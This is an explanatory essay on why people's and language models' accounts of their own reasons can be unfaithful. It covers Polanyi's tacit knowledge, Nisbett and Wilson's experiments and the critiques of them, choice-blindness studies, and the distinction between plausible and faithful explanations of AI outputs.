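# Unreliable verbal reports of judgment and skill, in people and in AI models

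## How a verbal report can fail and how to check it

A verbal report is anything a person says or writes about how they reached a judgment or carried out a task. Doctors give verbal reports when they justify a diagnosis, witnesses when they explain why they picked someone from a lineup, and coaches when they tell a beginner how to swing a club. Psychologists have argued for a century or more about how far to trust these reports. AI researchers now face a similar question, because language models also give reasons for their answers.

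### Three failures

Suppose an antiques dealer's estimates for old chairs, over a year, are close to what the chairs sell for at auction. Her explanations of how she reached those estimates may still be wrong.

She may name the wrong cause. When a customer asks why a walnut armchair is worth $900, she points to the carving on the back. Yet she would have asked $900 for the same chair with a plain back. What moved her was the wear on the feet, from which she gathered that nobody had replaced them. If she believes the carving story she is confabulating, which means giving a false account of one's own reasons without intending to deceive. (A dealer who knows better and talks up the carving to please a buyer is simply lying.)

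The dealer may leave things out. "The feet are original" is true, but an apprentice who priced chairs by their feet alone would often get the price wrong, because the dealer also went by the color of the wood under the seat, the weight of the chair in her hands and much else that she did not mention. No report is complete, so how serious an omission is depends on what the listener needs, and a buyer needs far less detail than an apprentice.

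Explaining a judgment can also make it worse. Suppose the dealer's employer makes her talk through every valuation as she makes it. Carving is easier to talk about than the color of old wood, so she begins to rely more on the carving, and her estimates drift away from the auction results. Reactivity is any change in performance caused by having to give a verbal report. It can also be an improvement, since talking might make her turn over a chair she would otherwise have only glanced at. One harmful form is verbal overshadowing, in which people recognize or perform something worse after describing it in words.

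Any of these failures can occur without the others. The dealer may say correctly that she goes by the feet, then miss a replaced rail on the next chair because she is thinking about feet. She may also have told customers the false carving story for twenty years and priced no worse for it. Evidence that explaining hurts performance therefore doesn't show whether the explanation was true. She can name only real causes and still omit most of them, or list every real cause and add the carving, which had no effect. A reason she gives after writing the price tag cannot have altered that price, though it may alter the next one.

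A person can accurately report how they made a judgment even if the judgment is poor. For example, a bad dealer who prices everything by the maker's stamp, and says so, has described his method correctly.

### Tacit knowledge

The dealer may have left things out because she is unable to say more, not because she was careless. Tacit knowledge shows in a person's performance, but the person cannot fully put it into words. The usual motto for it, "we can know more than we can tell," comes from Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009). Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, had already made the point in an article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where his first examples are cycling and swimming. A person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

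Polanyi extended this idea from bodily skills to recognition. He observed that almost any description of an acquaintance also fits millions of other people, yet we could tell her apart from all of them at a glance. British police at the time had witnesses build a likeness from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the picture could serve only as one clue among others. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but have to learn how to use what they have read by seeing patients. A taxonomist needs years of practice to become expert at classifying new insects, and the antiques dealer's skill is of the same kind.

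Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. He argued that in any skilled act, a person attends to the whole, which he called focal awareness, while relying on its parts, which he called subsidiary awareness. A batsman watches the ball while relying on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misplays the stroke. Polanyi held that nobody can rely on a thing in this way while attending exclusively to the thing itself. If so, attending to the parts of a skill would impair it, and attending to them completely would stop it.

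Polanyi describes all of the dealer's troubles in a few pages, through the cyclist with no idea, the cyclist with the wrong idea and the batsman who looks at his bat. But his case for the harm rests largely on everyday examples and on Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how people perceive wholes, and these do not show how often the harm occurs or how large it is. He also accepted that studying the separate movements of a skill can help in training, and that picking apart a familiar appearance can deepen a person's grasp of it, provided that they put the pieces back together afterward.

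Polanyi warned against taking "tacit" to mean unconscious. A downhill skier, he pointed out, is fully conscious of steering his whole body but cannot state the principles that keep him upright. Other people may still be able to discover tacit knowledge. A study of a cyclist's movements, for example, may well reveal how she stays upright. Polanyi replied that she knew how to do it before the study but could not tell how, and that a pupil who learned the separate movements would still have to discover the knack of coordinating them. Someone with the right instruments who is checking a verbal report may therefore be able to state part of what the expert cannot.

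### Plausible and faithful explanations

The dealer's story about the carving would convince most listeners, but that is weak evidence that it is true. Anyone who has watched a few auctions knows that carving can make a chair valuable, so she could give this reason from general knowledge, without drawing on anything about how she arrived at this particular price. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) suggests that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Even if that claim is too strong, a speaker can be fluent because she is good with words and confident because her story is coherent, whether or not the story is true.

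People's reports of what they perceive deserve more trust than their reports of what caused their actions or judgments. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a speaker who says that cilantro tastes like soap to her. Listeners reasonably accept this because people are generally reliable about such things. If she adds that this is why she left the restaurant early, she is making a causal claim, and her reliability about tastes does not extend to it. Likewise, the dealer's report of having noticed the carving is fairly reliable, but the dealer's claim that the carving raised the price is much less so.

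AI researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds reasonable to a listener, and faithful if it correctly states what produced the judgment or output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stressed in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have one property without the other. The carving story is plausible but unfaithful. If the dealer had priced a chair high because it looked like her grandmother's, and said so, her explanation would be faithful but implausible to most customers.

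Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, because raters who already understood how the program worked would not need the explanation. They also argued that an explanation can help its user without being faithful. They imagined a program that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the program reached its answers. When the stakes are higher, as when a judge reads a program's account of why a defendant is likely to reoffend, Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case.

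They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation approximates the process and loses some information about it. This fits the dealer's account, which becomes less faithful with each false cause she adds and less complete as she leaves out real ones.

### Language models and their parts

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. It can answer questions and carry out tasks. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is called an activation, a word also used for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces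 on a given input. Activations change with the input even though the weights stay fixed while people use the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes activations as the long lists of numbers between the input words and the output words.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on additional data, after its initial training, to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. According to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing out the steps can make answers more accurate and can also indicate how the model arrived at them. Anyone can measure the gain in accuracy by marking the answers, but correct answers don't show whether the steps are faithful, meaning that they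 reflect how the model reached its answer.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train them. In one common kind of fine-tuning, the reward comes from human raters, who can see whether an explanation reads well but not whether it matches the model's computation. This gives some reason to expect explanations that are plausible but false. Such an explanation is also called a confabulation, though for a model the word describes only the output and implies nothing about intent.

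### Independent records

To check a report, researchers need an independent record, meaning evidence about the real process that does not come from the report. Šekrst and Geld state this requirement strongly, saying that the test must rely on something the explanation cannot influence. Researchers use several kinds of independent record.

- In a randomized manipulation, the researcher changes one feature by chance, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which of a batch of similar chairs get a famous maker's label, and sees whether the dealer's prices follow.
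- For a recorded choice, the researcher notes which of two chairs the dealer preferred before asking her why, so that there is something to hold her later account against.
- A statistical model fitted to many choices estimates how much age, condition, maker and carving each counted in several hundred of her prices, and these estimates, called decision weights, can then stand beside the weights she gives in words.
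- A performance test compares her accuracy when she has to explain with her accuracy when she works in silence.
- In an intervention inside a network, the researcher changes an activation on purpose and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

These records are evidence about different things. Only the performance test bears directly on harm, and it doesn't show whether the explanation was true. The coin toss can show that labels raised the dealer's prices on average, but not that the label raised the price of this chair. A recorded choice can show that the dealer never did what she described, but even when her account matches the choice, the reason she gave may be wrong. The fitted model depends on which attributes the analyst included. If nobody recorded the color of the wood under the seat, its effect will be missing from the model or counted under another attribute.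 If carved chairs are usually also old, the prices alone may not be enough to tell which attribute the dealer used.

Intervening inside a network tests the process behind a judgment most directly, and nobody can do the equivalent to a dealer during a valuation. But more than one description of an activation may predict the same change in output. Šekrst and Geld point out that a researcher can show an internal state affects a model's choice and still not know whether to call it a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward a particular answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on these methods, adds that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models.

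A simpler test, which needs no access to the network, is to change the wording around a task while keeping the task situation the same. Szeider (2026) argues in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* that a model's report on its own state should stay the same under this change if it is faithful. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a model that always produced the same stock phrase would pass. But Szeider grants that failure can mean either that the report is unfaithful or that the new wording changed the internal state it describes.

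A person can report their reasons correctly without introspection, which means learning about one's own mental process by a route that an outside observer lacks. If the dealer says that good condition raised the price, and the coin tosses and the fitted model support her report, she may only be repeating what every dealer knows. To test for this with an observer comparison, the researcher gives another person the same visible facts, the chair and the price, and asks that person to guess the reasons. If the outsider does just as well, the dealer's report may be true, but it is not evidence of introspection. If the dealer does better, she knew something that the outsider did not, though it may only have been a memory of her earlier prices.

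## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on stated reasons

Most people can give their mother's maiden name but can't say how they retrieved it. Yet they readily explain why they took a job or why they like a friend. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, thought this difference needed explaining. Several psychologists had already proposed that people cannot observe their own higher mental processes, such as judging, choosing and solving problems. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that these psychologists had no data on judgment or choice and were extrapolating from research on perception and memory. The earlier proposals also didn't explain where people's fluent answers came from.

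Nisbett and Wilson compared what people said had affected them with an independent record, which came mainly from experiments like the coin toss with the antiques dealer's labels. Some of the evidence came from earlier work by other psychologists, and some from small studies that the two ran themselves, with little deception and on topics that few people would have a reason to lie about.

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong about the causes of their responses. But most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did have an effect. Even so, their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life.

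### Causes that people missed

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident, when they tried without success to alter the smell of some garments on display. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 378 passersby to choose the best of four different nightgowns, and 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In both studies, people chose the right-most article far more often than chance would predict, and they preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a madman.

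Because the stockings were identical, no difference between the pairs could explain why shoppers chose one more often. But the results show an effect of position across the group, not on each shopper. About a quarter of the shoppers would have taken the right-most pair even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied its influence were probably correct, though not all of them could have been. It was unclear why position mattered, but Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people were shopping around, passing over the first pairs they looked at in favor of later ones.

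In another study, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs and later did a word association task that included naming a detergent. Some had memorized the pair "ocean-moon," which was meant to bring the brand Tide to mind. All eight pairs chosen for this purpose made the target answer more common, raising its average frequency from 10% to 20%. Immediately afterward, the students explained their answers. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

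When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To find out whether these students had really noticed an influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word, which is the number of students who reported an influence divided by the number whom the pair had influenced. They estimated the second number as the number of target answers from students who had studied the pair minus the number from students who had not.

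As an example with invented numbers, suppose forty students study "ocean-moon" and forty do not. Eight students in the first group and four in the second say "Tide." About four students in the first group would presumably have said "Tide" anyway, which leaves four whom the pair influenced. If one student reports an influence, the ratio of reported to actual influences is 1/4, or 25%, and at least three students have missed it. If six students report an influence, the ratio is 6/4, or 150%, and at least two of them are mistaken.

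The real ratios ran from 0 to 244%. If the students could detect the influence, the ratio should have been near 100% for every word. For some words, nobody reported an influence that had probably occurred, and for others, many more students reported one than the word pair could have affected. Some of this spread may be chance, because the measure divides by the difference between two small counts. If two more students in the second invented group had said "Tide," the same six reports would have given a ratio of 300%. Even a ratio of 100% would not establish awareness, since the students who reported an influence might not be the ones it had affected.

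In the halo study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was pleasant and enthusiastic, and in the other he was rigid and distrustful of his students. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects judgments of particular traits. The students strongly denied that this had happened to them. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. His mannerisms may have differed between the two versions, but it is less likely that his accent did.

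Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931 with a puzzle. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay around the room. People quickly found the easier solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but each time Maier told them to do it a different way. The hard solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging like a pendulum, and catch it while holding the other. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered around the room. The person then typically found the hard solution within 45 seconds.

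Maier immediately asked each of them how the idea had come. They said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. One, a psychology professor, described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. When Maier kept questioning them, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even these people may not have been reporting anything they had observed in themselves. Before giving the useful hint, Maier showed some people a hint he had found to be useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson admired this work but granted that it used a single kind of problem and that spatial reasoning may be especially hard to put into words. Partly for this reason, most of their own studies used verbal material.

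Other evidence came from experiments in which researchers misled people about the causes of their feelings. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave some volunteers a placebo pill that they said would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, then gave them electric shocks of increasing strength. Volunteers who could blame these symptoms on the pill tolerated four times as much current as those who could blame only the shocks. Yet only 3 of 12 in the pill group reported making this connection. A typical explanation was that the volunteer had built radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, volunteers typically found it interesting and thought that many people probably did reason that way, but that they themselves had not.

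The volunteers may have been right about what went on in their heads, and the psychologists' theory wrong. Nisbett and Wilson replied that the reports would still be flawed, because the experiment showed that something in the instructions about the pill had made the difference, whatever the process was, and people's explanations did not mention it. Their reply is weaker for a companion study of insomnia. Insomniacs who took a placebo that they believed would arouse them reported falling asleep 28% faster, and they attributed this to an exam they had got through or an improving relationship. But the insomniacs reported their own sleep times, so the study used one verbal report to check another.

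Sometimes people did not notice that their minds had changed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing, which meant transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they put the students in discussion groups where a fellow student, whom the researchers had secretly briefed, argued persuasively against the view the others shared. Most of the students who had favored busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that the researchers had these on file and would check their answers. On average, the students who had favored busing recalled having opposed it. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their mind.

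### Causes that had no effect

People also made the opposite error of citing influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which an alcoholic woman, whose husband has just left her, accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Students read one of four versions, which included a passage about the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, both, or neither. Neither passage detectably changed the emotional impact that readers reported, and the averages differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had affected the impact, and those who thought it had increased the impact outnumbered those who thought it had reduced it by two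 and a half to one.

An average can hide effects that cancel out. If the description of the baby increased the impact for some readers and reduced it for others, both groups might have reported correctly. This explanation is unlikely for the description of the crib. Since 86% of readers said it increased the impact, it would have to have reduced the impact for the few others by enough to cancel that increase.

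Another 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jews in large cities. For some, a power saw was running in the hall outside, and for others the projector was out of focus. Neither distraction detectably affected the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who watched the out-of-focus film said this about the poor focus. Nisbett and Wilson described this second result as the one case in their studies where people had been reasonably accurate.

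Nisbett and Wilson found the same error with a reassuring phrase. They asked 75 students to predict how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment, and only some of the students read a description that included the phrase "no permanent damage." The phrase made no difference to the predictions. Yet a majority of those who had read it said that it had affected their prediction, and over 80% of these said that it had made them willing to take more.

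An unpublished study with Eugene Borgida and Amos Tversky tested whether people's reports of an influence would match its actual strength. Sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments, and some first learned how one participant had behaved. This information shifted their estimates strongly toward that participant's behavior in some cases and had no effect in others. The students reported relying on it moderately in every case.

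Wilson and Nisbett published another article in 1978 on four experiments of this design. People denied the influence of factors that had substantial effects and credited factors that had little or none. Wilson and Nisbett warned that research relying on such reports may be a poor guide to the true causes.

### A theory of plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people do not observe the causes of their judgments, so they explain them as anyone else would, using general knowledge of what tends to cause what. For example, a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party considers why people usually enjoy parties, instead of searching his memory for the process that produced his enjoyment. The obvious answer is that people enjoy parties when they like the other guests. He quickly checks this against what he knows privately, for instance that his worst enemies were not there. If nothing rules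 the explanation out, he says that he liked the people. On this account, his only advantage over a stranger is the private knowledge he uses in that check.

This general knowledge has several sources. Some of it consists of explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Some consists of shared cultural assumptions, such as that flowers put the recipient in a good mood. A person may also have noticed a correlation in her own life, although Nisbett and Wilson doubted how much this contributes, since people often overlook real correlations that they have no theory to expect. When all of these fail, a person can still judge whether the supposed cause resembles the effect. A loud noise seems like a plausible reason to dislike a film, but the position of a pair of stockings on a table does not seem like a reason to choose them. Maier's decoy may have been so convincing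 because seeing a weight on a string seems like a plausible source for the idea of tying a weight to a cord.

Under this theory, people may still usually be right about their reasons. A man who is hit by a stranger will say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. Reports should be accurate when the real cause comes readily to mind and is plausible, and when few other plausible causes are available. They should be inaccurate when the cause is something like the order of the options or another person's tone of voice. People also easily overlook the effect of things that did not happen. If a colleague never greets a woman, she may sense from this that he dislikes her, but attribute her impression to some remark he made. People also expect large effects to have large causes, so insomniacs blame anxiety or the stress in their lives and overlook an overheated bedroom.

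Nisbett and Wilson thought that giving reasons feels like looking inward because people confuse the process of thinking with its contents. They accepted that a person knows much that an observer does not, including her present sensations, what she is attending to, her plans and her past, and that she can often report the intermediate steps of her thinking. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. But this does not explain how he had retrieved his uncle's name. People also keep mistaken theories because experience seldom disproves them. An insomniac who blames stress, then sleeps well on the most stressful night of the year, can decide that the stress must have exhausted him.

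The theory allows for correct reports, so testing it requires comparing participants' reports with observers' judgments. Nisbett and Wilson's own studies included some rough comparisons of this kind. Students who read *Rabbit, Run* without the two passages predicted almost exactly the effects that the other readers mistakenly reported. After the word-pair study, observers judged how likely each pair was to produce its target answer. Their judgments agreed somewhat with the students' reports, but both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

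### The job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory directly in an experiment published in 1977. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five factors independently. Four were details that the file either included or left out: that the applicant was physically attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the participant expected to meet her or a different applicant.

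Each participant then judged how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients' problems the applicant seemed. She also rated how each fact had affected each judgment. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was quite attractive would affect their liking for that person.

Nisbett and Wilson expected everyone to do well on the intelligence judgment, because people broadly agree about what counts as a sign of intelligence, and badly on the other three. They reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such relationship.

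| Judgment | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses | Participants' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The participants were highly accurate about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, and so were the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. The participants' reports about their other judgments had little to do with what had influenced them, and the observers were again about as accurate as the participants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection gives two of the errors. Participants denied that expecting to meet the applicant had affected how flexible they thought she was, when it had a major influence. They also said that the spilled coffee had affected how sympathetic she seemed, when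 it had not.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter definition of awareness. Psychologists had usually counted a person as aware of an influence if she reported it correctly. Under the new definition, she also had to be more accurate than the observers. This is arguably the most useful idea in their paper, because it applies to any verbal report that someone can check against a measurement.

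These correlations are imprecise because each compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact about the applicant. The usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .14 would run from about −.85 to .91, so the participants' poor accuracy on any one judgment might be due to chance. Their agreement with observers was also calculated from five pairs at a time, but it was high for all four judgments, which is harder to attribute to chance.

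### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson raised several objections to their own conclusions. The influences they studied were often necessary for a response but not sufficient. A student might have said "Tide" both because of the word pair and because his mother kept a box of it in the laundry room. He would then have been right to mention his mother, and she may even have been the more important cause. People may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and they may have reported influences that had no effect because they thought the experimenter expected them to.

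Some of these objections explain more of the results than others. The presence of a second cause can explain why a shopper mentions the weave of the stockings and leaves out their position, but not why she denies, when asked, that position had any effect. Embarrassment can explain that denial, but it cannot easily explain why students said that a passage in a novel had moved them when it had made no difference.

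In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that their new data did not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants can infer what the researcher hopes to find. The film study looks vulnerable to this criticism because the experimenter apologized for the poor viewing conditions before asking about the noise, which would suggest to participants that the noise was supposed to matter. But the experimenter made the same apology to students who had watched a blurred film, and most of them said that the blur had not affected their ratings.

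Adair and Spinner also objected to using the similarity between participants' and observers' answers as evidence. When both groups are accurate, as they were on intelligence, the participants might have looked inward while the observers guessed well, and the correlation would be the same. The objection is weaker where both groups made the same mistakes, because people with accurate access to their own judgments would have no reason to share an outsider's errors.

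In the best-known reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a form that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. The observer comparison partly answers the first objection, since a participant who was more accurate than the observers would seem to be evidence against the theory. But Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a person may sometimes explain her behavior better than an observer can because she knows her past reactions or what she was attending to, and they counted this as knowledge of contents. Without a clear line between contents and process, a defender of the theory could explain away almost any success this way.

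Smith and Miller also argued that participants could not observe causes as these experiments defined them. The experiments measured an effect as the difference between the averages of two groups, and each participant belonged to only one group. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never read the same file without it. To say how the spill had affected her judgment, she would have to work out what she would have thought of the applicant otherwise. If she gets this wrong, she may just be bad at imagining alternatives, and may still know a good deal about how she reached her actual judgment.

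Group averages can hide this sort of knowledge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coffee did not lower Ann's opinion of the applicant at all but lowered Beth's by two points. Both women exaggerate the effect by two points, so Ann reports an effect of two and Beth an effect of four. Their average report is three and the average effect is one, which looks like poor self-knowledge. Yet the difference between their reports matches the real difference between the effects, which an observer who gave the same estimate for everybody would have missed. In the actual experiment, nobody could measure the effect on each woman separately, because each judged one applicant once.

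Smith and Miller criticized several of the studies for using inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalyzed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They recommended that psychologists stop asking whether people have such access and study the conditions under which they have it. Robert MacCoun suggested in *In Search of Introspection* (1983) that people may be able to report causes accurately when they process information attentively. Experiments published in 2025 followed individuals through many choices and found their reports more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest.

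The psychologist Peter White also attacked the argument twice, in a 1980 article described in its subtitle as a refutation and in a 1988 review, *Knowing More About What We Can Tell*. The review's subtitle lists introspective access and the accuracy of causal reports separately. This distinction is useful because a person might observe much of her own thinking and still be wrong about what caused it.

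In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Russell Hurlburt (1990) objected that the conclusion was too broad. He wrote that the studies covered a few kinds of mental process and could support only the claim that people report some or many processes badly. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them in the middle of a process, told them in advance to pay attention to it, and coached them in how to observe it. Hurlburt's own method did all three. When a beep sounded, his participants described whatever they were experiencing at that moment, and he did not ask them why they were experiencing it. Hurlburt accepted that meeting those conditions does not make the descriptions accurate, but it does mean that the stocking study provides little evidence about them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon offered another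 defense, which concerned people who report their thoughts while still working on a task.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, takes the separation between process and cause furthest. It argues that skeptics who cite the stocking study test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, when introspection is supposed to be about the process itself. It also says these skeptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it afterward.

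The argument applies to the stockings roughly as follows. A shopper looks along the row, compares each pair with the one before, and comes to feel that the final pair has the finest knit. The order of the pairs may have influenced her comparisons even though she wasn't comparing their positions. If she says she compared the knit and the last pair seemed best, she may have described her decision correctly without knowing why that pair seemed best. Nisbett and Wilson's guess that people were shopping around fits this reading fairly well, since a person can notice herself moving along a row without knowing that this favors the last pair.

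The argument protects the shopper's account of what she did and felt more than it protects her stated reason. The stockings were identical, so a finer knit cannot have made the last pair better, and a shop would learn more about how to sell stockings from the layout of the table than from her answer. People who ask "Why did you choose that one?" usually want to know what caused the choice. If introspection does not extend to causes, it cannot answer that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same possibility, and notes that few philosophers now treat the causes of our attitudes and behavior as the main thing about which people have privileged knowledge.

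### What Wilson later held

Wilson later narrowed the claim. In 1977, he and Nisbett had concluded that even people's correct reports about their higher mental processes did not come from direct introspective awareness. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, wrote that people lack "complete access" to the reasons for their feelings, attitudes and judgments, which leaves room for partial access. They held that introspection reveals the contents of consciousness, including at least some current thoughts and feelings, but that no amount of introspection gives direct access to nonconscious processes. In their view, people have to infer these processes, and they build a story around what they do know.

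This version keeps the theory of plausible causes almost unchanged. According to Wilson and Dunn, people fill the gaps with reasons that fit their cultural and personal theories and come easily to mind, without recognizing that these reasons are incomplete or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions continuing objections to the methods, but reports that psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept the broader conclusion that people have less of an advantage in knowing what influenced their own judgments than most other people assume.

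Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in the recent study of consciousness but no experimental program was building on it. They set out to start one by secretly switching photographs, so that people explained choices they had not made.

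## Reasons given for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to switch the photographs participants had chosen. An experimenter held up two black-and-white photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. He laid both face down and slid one across the table, and she picked it up and explained her choice. On some trials, he had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so about two seconds after choosing one woman, the participant was holding a picture of the other.

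Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs of photographs and gave reasons for six of their choices. The experimenter had switched the photographs in three of those six. Two participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. Without them, there were 118 participants and 354 switches.

Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Depending on their group, they had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. The two-second and five-second groups did not differ significantly, while people with unlimited time noticed more. Even with unlimited time and less similar pairs, participants noticed no more than 27%. In interviews afterward, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the switched photographs. Including these later detections, participants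 caught no more than 26% of the switches across all groups. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness."

Some of the reasons people gave fit only the face they had rejected. One man who had chosen a blond woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons fit only the original choice. A man holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Many reasons, such as her nice face, would have fit either woman.

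Nisbett and Wilson could show that position affected shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers were wrong to deny it. Johansson and colleagues had a record of each person's choice, so they could show that an individual report was false. For example, a participant who had chosen a photograph of a blond woman could not have chosen it for the woman's dark hair. Participants also did not have to work out what they would have done under other conditions, which Smith and Miller had criticized the earlier experiments for requiring. But when a participant received the photograph she had chosen and said that she liked the eyes, the researchers could not tell from the record whether the eyes had influenced her choice.

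### The wording of the reasons

In the 2005 experiment, raters scored people's reports for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch. They found no difference between the two kinds of report, though the two might sound different if people invent reasons after a switch but look inward the rest of the time. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but in only 5% of those reports.

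In 2006, Johansson and colleagues made a more thorough comparison, using new reports from 80 people. They left out the switches that people had noticed and compared 228 reports on unswitched photographs with 163 on switched ones. In half of the sessions, the experimenter nodded and prompted to keep the participant talking for up to a minute. They counted hedges such as "I suppose," pauses, laughter, long words, changes of tense, and the pronouns that liars tend to use less.

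Two of more than 30 measures differed significantly. In the longer reports, people used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives when describing the face they had really chosen. With so many comparisons, one or two such differences are likely to arise by chance, and neither of these appeared in the 2005 reports. The same method detected more than twenty differences between men's and women's reports, so it was not too crude to find any.

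Johansson and colleagues had predicted huge differences between the reasons people gave for their real choices and for choices they had not made. In a commentary, the neuroscientists James Moore and Patrick Haggard took the similarity to imply that people may justify real choices by the same process they use to invent reasons. That would fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves with plausible causes.

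But similar wording is fairly weak evidence of a similar source. The 2006 article mentions that untrained people do no better than chance at spotting lies from the words alone, and that specialized software reaches only 60 to 65% accuracy. If deliberate lies read so much like the truth, sincere confabulations might too, even if true reports have a different source. Participants in both conditions were also looking at a face while they described it, which would tend to make the descriptions alike. In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues wrote only that introspection about some decisions may sometimes be confabulatory, and they left open how much confabulation the ordinary reports contain.

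### Jam, tea and politics

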